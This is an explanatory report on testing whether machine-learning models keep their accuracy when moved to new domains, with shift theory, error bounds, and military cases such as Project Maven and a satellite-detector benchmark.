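# Checking whether a machine-learning model still works in a new domain, and sharing models across military domains

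## What it means for a model to work in a new domain

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its answers from patterns in a large set of examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles and aircraft in overhead images, sort radar and radio signals, and drive uncrewed supply trucks. A model built with examples from one region, sensor or season is often used on data from another. Its accuracy there may be lower, and its output may not show this. An image model, for example, can still draw boxes around objects and give them high confidence scores. The usual cause of lower accuracy is distribution shift, which is any difference between the statistics of the old data and those of the new.

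### What a test score measures

To build a model that marks military vehicles in aerial photographs, developers collect photographs and people label the vehicles in them. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. An image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), they generally have no straightforward interpretation. Nobody can tell from them what the model will do with a photograph of a snow-covered field, for example. Developers therefore keep part of the labelled data, typically 10 to 30 percent, out of the training and count how often the model is right on it.

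This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a change of setting, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) write in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, that the field classically assumes training and test data share one distribution, and that real applications often violate this assumption.

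The mathematics makes the dependence plain. Write x for an input (a photograph), y for the right answer and f for the model. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give the error rate as

R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

where L is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong, and p(x, y) is the probability of meeting that input together with that answer. The error rate is an average, and p supplies the weights. If p changes, R can change although nobody has touched f.

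Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle model is right on 98% of clear photographs and 70% of hazy ones. If nine in ten test photographs are clear, its score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70, or about 95%. On a coast where eight in ten photographs are hazy, its score falls to about 76%. A larger test set from the same collection would not have made the 95% a better guide to accuracy on the coast. A score of 95% has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way on 1,000 photographs, and about a tenth of that on 100,000, but this margin covers only chance differences in which photographs were drawn from the original collection.

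### Two meanings of "domain"

The source domain is the setting, with its data, in which developers trained a model, and the target domain is the new setting in which somebody wants to use it. Houben and colleagues list three formal definitions of a domain: a space of possible inputs with a probability distribution over it; the same space and distribution with a rule that assigns the right answer to each input; and a set of labelled examples from a joint distribution p(x, y). The choice of definition matters when two theatres yield identical photographs but differ in which vehicles are hostile. Under the inputs-only definition, the theatres are one domain with two tasks, but under the joint definition they are two domains. The joint definition suits the purpose here because a commander cares whether the answers are right.

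The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), a standards body for geographic data, gives a civilian example in its Testbed-19 report on transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned in one domain to help in another. The source data are three-band Landsat satellite images of the United States, labelled "corn", "soy" and "other". The target data are Landsat images of Poland in the same three bands, labelled "wheat", "alfalfa" and "other". Both the landscape and the set of labels change. The same problem arises for a military model when an opponent fields a vehicle type that had no label in the training data.

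Soldiers use the word "domain" differently. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's forces, lists the domains as maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace. Nations differ over what they count as an operational domain, according to a multinational report by the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC). *Defining the ‘Domain’ in Multi-Domain*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, points out that joint doctrine does not define the physical domains. In this report, "warfare domain" means any of the five on NATO's list.

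A warfare domain is a place or medium in which forces operate, while a source or target domain is a body of data with its statistics. If a navy moves a ship detector from summer to winter, the data change but the warfare domain is still the sea. A translation model that an army gives to a navy moves to a new warfare domain but may process much the same kind of documents as before. The table lists typical moves and how each affects an image model's data.

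| Move | Example | What changes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre | Desert to forest | Backgrounds, buildings, the mix of vehicles |
| Sensor | Daylight camera to thermal camera | The meaning of every pixel value |
| Season | Summer to winter | Snow, bare trees, long shadows |
| Platform | Satellite to low-flying drone | Viewing angle, size of objects in pixels, blur |
| Service | Army to navy | The objects of interest and how often they appear |
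| Ally | One nation's forces to another's | Equipment, labelling rules, who counts as friendly |

None of these moves is certain to reduce a model's performance. Houben and colleagues name changes in weather and camera setup as sources of domain mismatch in automated driving, and researchers in several fields have measured losses from such changes, some large.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

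The joint probability of an input and its right answer splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each class is. P(y|x) is the probability of each class given the input, and P(x|y) is how common each input is within a class. The joint distribution of inputs and classes can be written as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and holds the other fixed.

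**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. (Statisticians call an input variable a "covariate".) For example, a vehicle detector trained on summer photographs might be used in January. The right answer for any given photograph is unchanged, since a tank under snow is still a tank, but most of the photographs are now of kinds that were rare or absent in training. A perfect model would be unaffected, because it would have the right answer for every x. Real models only approximate P(y|x), and the approximation is good where training examples were plentiful, so the harm comes from errors where examples were scarce. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the harm with a case in which the best possible boundary between two classes moves, but strictly this cannot happen while P(y|x) stays fixed.

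**Label shift**, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Targets become rarer or more common, but each class looks the same as before. A worked case shows why this can be harmful.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of targets, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of everything else unflagged. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are real targets. If its developers tested it on 1,000 objects, half of them targets, it would flag 475 of the 500 targets and 25 of the 500 other objects. Of its 500 alarms, 475 would be correct, so its precision would be 95%.

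Now send it over an area where 1% of objects are targets. Among 10,000 objects there are 100 targets, and it flags 95. There are also 9,900 other objects, and it wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495. Of 590 alarms, 95 are right, and precision is about 16%. In general, with π for the share of targets,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The detector still distinguishes targets from trucks as well as it did before. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, so a report that gave only accuracy would show no change, even though five in six alarms are now false. To restore 95% precision at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%. This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the other objects in the new area look like those in the old one. If they are tractors instead of trucks, specificity may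 change as well.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose a model that sorts armoured vehicles into hostile and friendly was trained in a theatre where only the enemy drives the T-72 tank. If an ally drives the T-72 in another theatre, "hostile" is the wrong answer there, even for an identical photograph. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025), a paper on software that predicts how pupils will answer, describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(y|x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. It is also the hardest to notice because inspecting the new photographs will not reveal it, which is one reason why every check needs either labels or assumptions.

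These kinds of shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. When targets become rarer, the overall mix of inputs P(x) changes too, so a change in unlabelled photographs could come from either label shift or covariate shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between them subtle. Label shift also alters P(y|x) for ambiguous inputs. A blurred shape that was as likely a launcher as a lorry when both were equally common is probably a lorry once launchers are scarce. Moreno-Torres and colleagues try to separate the two shifts by the direction of cause. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs determine the class, as a card-holder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift for those in which the class determines the inputs, as a disease determines its symptoms. Under that rule, most target detection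 is the second type of problem, and a new camera, which changes how every class looks, would count as concept shift. The two 2025 papers define the shifts without this causal condition. This report does the same, so it treats a new camera as covariate shift if the right answers stay the same.

A real move may change both factors at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside in 2012, when they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. It is doubtful that they are rarer for armed forces, since a new theatre can bring new terrain, new equipment and new allegiances together. Concept shift can also be hard to define, because checking whether the right answer for x has changed requires an x that occurs in both domains, and desert photographs and forest photographs may have none in common. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*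 (2025) addresses this with optimal transport, a method that finds how to move one distribution onto another with the least overall movement. The transport plan pairs source inputs with target inputs, and the paper defines concept shift as the average difference between the answers within the pairs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops the same idea and argues that it allows the shift to be estimated from data. However, the result depends on which inputs the chosen measure of distance treats as close, and the estimate requires labels from the target domain.

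### Verification, validation and the operating envelope

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves the user's need. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe this as the difference between building the system right and building the right system. The Department of Defense gives the example of a hypothetical detector of chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detection, training will penalize every missed attack and false alarms will increase. The finished detector may then meet its specification but be unusable on a mission.

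A change of domain widens this gap. The model still scores 95% on the old test set, so its verification still holds, but its validation does not, because the model is now needed for different conditions. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) therefore advises developers to specify separately the conditions under which they verify, calibrate, validate and apply a model. In its example, developers verify an ice-sheet model on simple solutions, calibrate it on the surface speed of one glacier, validate it on a decade of observed change, and then use it to forecast ice loss in 2100. At each step the process is more complex and there is less supporting data. Military models tend to have the same problem, since labelled images are scarcest for the theatre where no fighting has yet taken place.

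The operating envelope of a model is the set of conditions in which tests have shown, or its developers have good reason to expect, that it meets its requirement. The idea comes from physical machines such as aircraft, whose envelope might be a range of altitudes and speeds and the permitted weather. Within that envelope an aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly, so a few test flights support conclusions about the points between them. Where behaviour changes abruptly, as near the speed of sound, physics can predict it. With learned models, however, the Department of Defense cautions that small changes in input can cause large changes in output, that failures may be scattered through the middle of the envelope as well as along its edge, and that in most cases no theory predicts where they will be.

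Developers can list the conditions that the training data contained. Lanus and Freeman estimate the envelope from combinations of conditions, because a list of single conditions can hide gaps. For example, a data set with desert at noon and forest at dusk includes both desert and dusk, but not desert at dusk. They have used the same approach to study an aircraft detector moved between Southern and Northern California. They also report an experiment on satellite images of aircraft, in which researchers withheld one combination of conditions at a time, trained a fresh model on the rest, and compared its performance on test images with and without the missing combination. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and sensitivity. Season affected only sensitivity, and the satellite's maximum sideways viewing angle affected neither. These results come from one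 data set, and a different sensor might well reverse the ranking, but they show that testers can find out by experiment which conditions define an envelope.

### Use, adapt or reject

A check on a new domain should end with a decision to accept the model as it is, adapt it or reject it. Accepting it requires evidence that it meets the requirement in the target domain on the measure the mission depends on; the 16% precision above resulted from relying on the wrong measure. How to adapt a model depends on the type of shift. For label shift alone, a new threshold for raising an alarm may be enough, once someone knows how common targets are. Covariate shift usually requires fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a smaller set of new data. Concept shift requires new labels, because the old ones are now wrong. After any adaptation, the old test results no longer apply.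 If the user rejects the model, the alternatives are to go back to human analysts or an older method, or to start afresh. Rejecting a model by mistake also does harm, so the fair comparison is between the model and whatever would replace it.

Sharing models makes such checks necessary because a unit or ally that receives a model uses it outside the domain where its makers trained and tested it. Lanus and Freeman list among the known risks that people reuse pre-trained models in unsuitable settings and that warnings about a model do not reach its new users. The recipient therefore has to test the model as one in a new domain, regardless of its earlier score.

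## How much accuracy models have lost in new conditions

Calculating how much accuracy a model has lost in a new domain requires two scores on the same metric, one from the source domain and one from the target domain. The loss can be given in percentage points or as a share of the source score, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 20 points, or a quarter. Public reports on military models usually include only one of the two scores and seldom specify what the testers counted. Academic benchmarks include both, but for models that no armed force would field without changes.

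### A missile recogniser with a new sensor

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on that data at "maybe about 25 percent", and said the program's own estimate was 90 percent. Defense One originally reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated it in a news digest.

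The 90% may mean that the program's average confidence score was 0.9, or that nine in ten of its answers passed some threshold. If it was the average, a user with 100 identifications would expect about 90 to be right and would get 25. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Training does not ensure calibration on unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier typically computes a score for each class it knows and rescales the scores to add up to one. A high score therefore means that one known class fits much better than the others, which can happen even with an image unlike anything in the training data.

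Defense One called the change a subtle tweak. An analyst who knew the missile from the side would probably recognise it from above, but the two views may have little in common for a model that has learned patterns of pixels. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles, at minimum, all changed at once, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, similarly attributes what she calls brittle AI to having too many training images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, so developers increasingly use synthetic training data, which are artificial images generated from real ones.

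This evidence is thin. It consists of one official's remarks, and Defense One gives no score for the first sensor, no number of images and no definition of "accurate". The number of images matters because a score of 25% has a sampling error of about 19 points either way on 20 images, but less than 3 points on 1,000. Still, no plausible sampling error would bring 25% near 90%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is probably real if Simpson reported both figures correctly.

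### Project Maven's first deployment

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning, initially to drone video. The software went into use that December. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), it processed video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. It correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% after a little over a week. Between these measurements, the team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, while analysts corrected its mistakes.

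The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video, also from the Middle East but from a different region. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said that the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the earlier footage. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month, reports that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and that the project wanted a million by the end of January. The images were meant to cover a wide range of operating conditions. Allen gives altitude, the density of objects, image resolution and viewing angle as examples, but does not mention vegetation or livestock.

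The 60% figure doesn't show how much accuracy the software lost in the new region, because nobody published its accuracy on the archived video. If that was 85%, the software lost 25 points; if it was 65%, it lost five. The later 80% figure is no guide to accuracy at the next location, because the team had adjusted the software to one location with corrections from that location.

Later accounts of the first deployment are much less favourable. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose history of the project appeared in 2026, says it took place in Somalia. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), she says the marks on the screen flickered because the software assessed each video frame separately. For example, at 30 frames a second, a detector that finds an object in 60% of frames would leave it unmarked in about twelve frames every second. The software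 also marked far too much, and analysts soon stopped using it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), an unsigned review of Manson's book, adds that it labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the following year, it labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of the book, Kraus (2026) reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. This figure and the official 80% could both be correct if they measure different things. As an invented example, suppose a scene contains 100 objects, and the software names 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. Its accuracy on those objects is 80%. If it also draws 100 boxes around rocks and clouds, an analyst would find that 120 of its 200 boxes are wrong.

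The disagreement over how users received the software is harder to explain. Allen wrote that intelligence users praised it strongly, while Kraus relates that special operators found it useless and disconnected it. The two accounts also give different locations, so they may be describing different units, or officials may have obscured where the trial took place. Manson's version deserves more weight on the users' reactions, since she interviewed hundreds of people and the 2017 accounts relied on officials who needed the project to succeed. Her version also makes it unclear how much of the trouble came from distribution shift, because flickering marks and old computer systems would also have annoyed analysts in the region where the training video came from.

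### Maven outside the desert

Two press summaries from 2024 carry the best-known figures for Maven's accuracy. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), a report in the *Kyiv Independent*, states that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from an AI newsletter, gives the same 84% and 60% for "objects" rather than tanks. It attributes the human score to analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army rapid-deployment formation, and adds that Maven's training data emphasise deserts. Both summaries credit Bloomberg, where Manson had published a magazine article on the system after a demonstration at the corps. The 2024 figures are therefore not independent of the fuller ones from 2026.

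The gap between 84% and 60% is between people and software, so it doesn't measure the effect of a new domain. The software's drop from 60% to 30% in snow does reflect a change of domain, but it could have happened because the training data contained little snow or because a white-covered tank on white ground is hard for anyone to see. A score for soldiers looking at the same snowy images would help to separate these causes, but neither summary gives one. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had long struggled with this, partly because it lacked a human baseline for comparison.

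The same interview contains newer figures. Once the algorithms worked well enough in desert conditions, the team tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. The interview doesn't give the earlier accuracy, but *Point, click, destroy* puts it at 70% in Afghanistan. That review is unsigned, so it is a weak source, but if its figure is right, accuracy fell by at least 40 points, or more than half.

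In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. Manson mentions several kinds of failure. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, which is covariate shift, or the tanks they now had to find. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which they needed to do to assess battle damage. That last failure is partly a change of task, since an algorithm trained only with the label "tank" has not been trained to separate intact tanks from destroyed ones. The Americans collected satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover, but the retraining took time during the opening phase of a war, when the armed forces most wanted speed.

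Maven still made many mistakes after its accuracy recovered. According to the unsigned review, it produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after it entered service in Ukraine. At that rate, it would produce 10,000 false detections over 1,000 square kilometres. If the area held 50 Russian vehicles and the software found every one, about one detection in 200 would be correct. Yet Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven's help, passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a day. A poor detector can still be useful if people check its output and would otherwise have to search the whole area by eye. But they may not check it carefully. One officer told Manson that he approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

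The latest evidence concerns ship recognition and doesn't include precise accuracy figures. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them. Officials have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. If a drone boat has only one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can be enough to interrupt its tracking of a ship.

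### Satellite detectors across climate zones

A model can lose accuracy in a new setting because the setting is unfamiliar or because it is difficult, and a controlled study can separate the two effects. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) does this by testing a detector trained in one climate zone and others trained elsewhere on the same images from that zone. Since all the detectors face the same difficulty, the gap between them measures how much accuracy is lost by training elsewhere.

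The researchers sorted images from xView, a public collection with a resolution of 0.3 metres, by location into tropical, dry and temperate zones. They kept only the 16 of 60 object classes that appeared at least 30 times in every zone. They trained six detectors on each zone, all with default settings. Two of them, Grounding DINO and GLIP, build on foundation models, which are large models already trained on very broad collections of data.

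Their measure is mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, reaches a set threshold. For each class, average precision combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects found. The final score averages this over all classes and over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. This scoring is severe for small objects. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a car is about 15 pixels long and 6 wide, so a box of the right size but two pixels too far to one side has an overlap of only 0.5 and counts as correct at only the lowest threshold.

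The performance drop is

PD = 100 × (mAP_in − mAP_out) / mAP_in

where mAP_in is the score of the detector trained in the test zone and mAP_out is the average score of the detectors trained in the other two. The table shows mAP_in, then mAP_out, with the drop in brackets. (The study's percentages differ slightly from what the rounded scores would give.)

| Detector | Tested in tropical zone | Tested in dry zone | Tested in temperate zone |
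|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 7.2 → 3.9 (47%) | 7.5 → 6.0 (20%) | 7.7 → 3.4 (56%) |
| Mask R-CNN | 7.3 → 3.7 (49%) | 7.7 → 5.8 (25%) | 7.8 → 3.5 (55%) |
| TOOD | 7.8 → 4.0 (49%) | 7.8 → 6.1 (22%) | 8.2 → 4.0 (52%) |
| DINO | 11.0 → 5.6 (49%) | 9.6 → 8.0 (17%) | 11.0 → 5.6 (49%) |
| Grounding DINO | 12.9 → 7.5 (42%) | 10.8 → 10.0 (7%) | 13.1 → 7.1 (46%) |
| GLIP | 9.8 → 6.3 (36%) | 8.8 → 8.2 (7%) | 9.2 → 5.4 (41%) |

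The losses in the tropical and temperate zones are large. Al-Emadi and colleagues cite a gap of 55.7% from COCO-O, an earlier benchmark that tests detectors on sketches, cartoons and tattoos. The older detectors lost about as much accuracy when moved to the temperate zone.

In the dry zone the losses were small, less than one point of mAP for the two foundation models. This may be partly because the dry zone has less training data, with about 43,000 labelled objects against 117,000 in the tropical zone and 125,000 in the temperate zone. Detectors from the other zones were trained on nearly three times as many objects, which makes it easier for them to match a detector trained in the dry zone. The same imbalance exaggerates the losses in the tropical and temperate zones, because in each case one of the two detectors from other zones was trained on the small dry set. Equal training sets would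 have given a cleaner measure of the effect of climate alone.

The foundation models had the smallest drops in every zone, but a smaller drop does not always mean a better detector. In the temperate zone, GLIP lost 41% and DINO lost 49%, yet DINO scored slightly higher there when trained elsewhere, 5.6 against 5.4. The study reports the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the scores from training in the zone and training elsewhere. This mean is high only when both scores are high, and it was also higher for DINO, at 7.4 against 6.8. For use in a new zone, the score there matters more than the drop, and Grounding DINO had the highest score in all three zones.

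Every detector scored higher in an unfamiliar zone when it was trained on the other two zones instead of just one. Grounding DINO's score rose from 7.1 to 9.3 in the temperate zone, and its drop shrank from 46% to 29%. In the dry zone its score rose from 10.0 to 11.0, but its drop grew from 7% to 12% because the comparison score rose even more. Al-Emadi and colleagues conclude that training on several source domains helps detectors to generalise. The experiment supports this as practical advice, but two zones also contain more images than one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra images rather than the variety.

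The study is a limited guide to how military models would perform. Its scores are very low even in the zone where the detector was trained, and a good detector might lose a smaller or larger share of its accuracy. The study also includes only the classes common to all zones, so it does not test the detector on types of object missing from its training data. Such objects were part of the problem in Ukraine.

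The same work includes two data sets on disaster damage, one of floods in India and the United States and one of four North American hurricanes. The detectors mark buildings as damaged or undamaged. The work treats a change of place as covariate shift, but the share of damaged buildings also varies, from about 21% of the training examples for Hurricane Florence to 82% for Hurricane Matthew. A detector trained on one of these storms and used on the other therefore faces label shift too.

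The group has also studied classification, in which a model assigns one label to a whole image. For *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* (2026), Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli built a large data set to test models across regions of the world, because existing collections have few images of places such as Africa and Oceania. They compared recent techniques for helping models generalise to unseen domains and found all of them about equally weak. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, did better than the newest of these techniques when the researchers combined it with CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and their captions. As in the detection study, the breadth of the model's earlier training seems to have mattered more than a special method for coping with shift.

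### How the losses compare

As a share of the original score, the military losses are similar to the worst academic ones. Maven's fall from 70% to 30% in the Philippines is a loss of 57%, and its fall from 60% to 30% in snow is a loss of 50%. The largest drop between climate zones was 56%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the measures have little in common. The military cases are also a selected group, because a general is much more likely to talk about a program that failed with 90% confidence than about a detector that worked as well in a second country as in the first. Such anecdotes show that large losses happen, but not how often. The climate study is better evidence of how often they happen because it reports every combination it tested. The detector lost more than 40% in 11 of the 18 combinations and less than 20% in three.

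Only Simpson's case includes a confidence figure. High confidence in wrong answers may well be common, but these reports do not show that it is. In Somalia, the flickering boxes at least made the problem visible.

In all the Maven cases, the changes that mattered became clear after the software arrived. Scrub and animals caused difficulty in 2017, then green backgrounds, then snow and missing turrets, then spray on a lens. A team that listed conditions in advance, as Lanus and Freeman did for the aircraft detector in California, could have included snow but would have been less likely to think of the spray.

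## Why no check works without labels or assumptions

Users of a model often have thousands of photographs from a new theatre before anyone has labelled any. They can compare these with the training photographs, and they know how well the model scored in the source domain. But they can guarantee something about its accuracy in the target domain only if they also assume something about the correct labels there, and unlabelled photographs cannot confirm that assumption, however many there are.

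### The error bound

The standard guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that choose between two classes, such as "plane" and "no plane":

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, ε_T(h) is its error rate in the target domain, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source domain, which an ordinary test measures.

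The second term, ½ d(S, T), measures how far apart the inputs of the two domains are. Let H be the set of all models that the training algorithm could have produced. Any two of them disagree on some share of the source photographs and some share of the target photographs. Half the distance is the largest gap between those two shares that any pair in H produces:

½ d(S, T) = max |Pr_S[h ≠ h′] − Pr_T[h ≠ h′]|

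If one pair of models disagrees on 2% of source photographs and 12% of target photographs, half the distance is at least 10 percentage points. Calculating this needs no labels, because it only requires checking whether the two models agree, not whether they are right.

The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single model in H achieves on the two domains. If λ is small, one model could work well in both. λ may be large if the T-72 tank is hostile in one theatre and friendly in the other, because a model that labels an image of it correctly in one theatre would be wrong about the same image in the other.

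To prove the bound, call the best joint model h\*. Whenever h is wrong about a target photograph, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target photographs exceeds the rate on source photographs by at most half the distance. On source photographs they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 2%, the half-distance is 5 points and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 10%.

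Developers estimate the distance by mixing unlabelled photographs from both domains and training a second classifier to tell source from target. If there are equal numbers from each domain and the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate of half the distance is 1 − 2e. A classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 50%, which gives a distance of zero, while a perfect one gives the maximum. The estimate may be too small, because a better classifier might have separated the domains more accurately. This is unsafe because a guarantee needs a distance that is not underestimated.

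No similar method exists for λ, because counting a model's mistakes in the target domain requires the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiment, they treated λ as negligible. Engineers may overlook the term. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020), a presentation on the California aircraft detector, gives the bound as the sum of source error, transfer distance (a measure of how far the target data lie from the source data) and a "constant term" for model complexity and the like. But λ is not constant, because it depends on the right answers in each target domain. If engineers set a limit only on distance, they could approve a model for a theatre where the images look familiar but the right answers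 have changed.

Developers can also try to shrink the distance by training a model on features that look the same in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues) gives a counterexample in which a model uses such features and has a small error in the source domain but still fails in the target domain.

### Why the bound rarely certifies a model

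An upper bound is useful for certification only if it lies below the error rate the user can tolerate. Suppose the second classifier tells source from target correctly 75% of the time. Half the distance is then 50 points, so the bound is at least 50%, the error rate of a coin toss on a two-class problem. To keep this term below 5 points, the classifier must be right less than 52.5% of the time, but desert and forest photographs are much easier to separate than that. A faint mark that a new camera leaves on every image could also push the distance to its maximum without affecting the detector, so a high bound does not show that a model will fail.

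Ben-David and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained classifiers to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, with clothing as the target domain and other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, on an error scale that runs from 0 to 1. More distant sources did give higher errors, so the distance was useful for ranking sources even though it could not be used to certify any of them.

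The full bound also includes an allowance for estimating the distance from a finite sample. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, it is

4 √((2v log 2m + log 40) / m)

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models in H are. In the review experiment v was 1,601. With 5,500 reviews from each domain the allowance comes to about 9.3, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each. Ben-David and colleagues left the allowance out and said that their data were far too few for meaningful numerical bounds. Large image models are much more flexible than these classifiers, which makes the problem worse.

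These bounds are loose partly because they must hold for every model in H at once, when the user has only one. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, call such bounds "often vacuous in practice" for this reason. Newer bounds, including theirs, apply to a single model and are much tighter, but they assume that one rule gives the right answers in both domains, which sets λ to zero.

### Two theatres with the same photographs

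The aircraft detector that Cody and colleagues trained on images from Southern California was right on 93% of the images from Northern California. If another region had exactly the same images as Northern California but every right answer were reversed, the detector would give the same output and be right on 7% of them.

A procedure that receives only the images, the model and the source data has identical inputs in both cases, so it must produce the same estimate. If it estimates 93%, it is off by 86 points in the second case. If it estimates 50%, it is off by 43 points in both. Any estimate is off by at least 43 points in at least one case, however many photographs the procedure receives. In the error bound, only λ differs between the two cases. With a source error of 2% and a half-distance of 5 points, an error of 93% requires a λ of at least 86%.

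No real theatre reverses every answer, but the argument also applies to smaller changes. Suppose the detector is 93% accurate and correctly marks aircraft in 20% of the images. If an opponent replaces half of those aircraft with decoys that look identical from above, accuracy drops to 83% and precision drops too, even though the images are the same.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a version of this for methods that try to learn a good target model from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It considers three conditions: covariate shift, a small distance between the two domains' inputs, and a small λ. The last two together are sufficient for learning a good target model, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In either case, for any method and any number of examples, there are domains that meet both conditions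 where the method has at least a 50% chance of producing a model with an error of 50% or more. The proofs place mild requirements on the set H, which simple cut-off rules on a line already satisfy.

Covariate shift assumes only that the same input has the same answer in both domains, which helps little when the domains share few inputs. In one example, source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point in class 0 and every target point in class 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains. With 1,000 points of each kind, half the distance between the domains is only 0.1 percentage points, yet a cut-off rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 target points. Two photographs are almost never identical, so the assumption is no help with a new photograph unless similar photographs also tend to have the same answer. Ben-David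 and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, find that even under very strong assumptions the number of examples needed grows without limit as the space of possible inputs grows, though most of those examples can be unlabelled.

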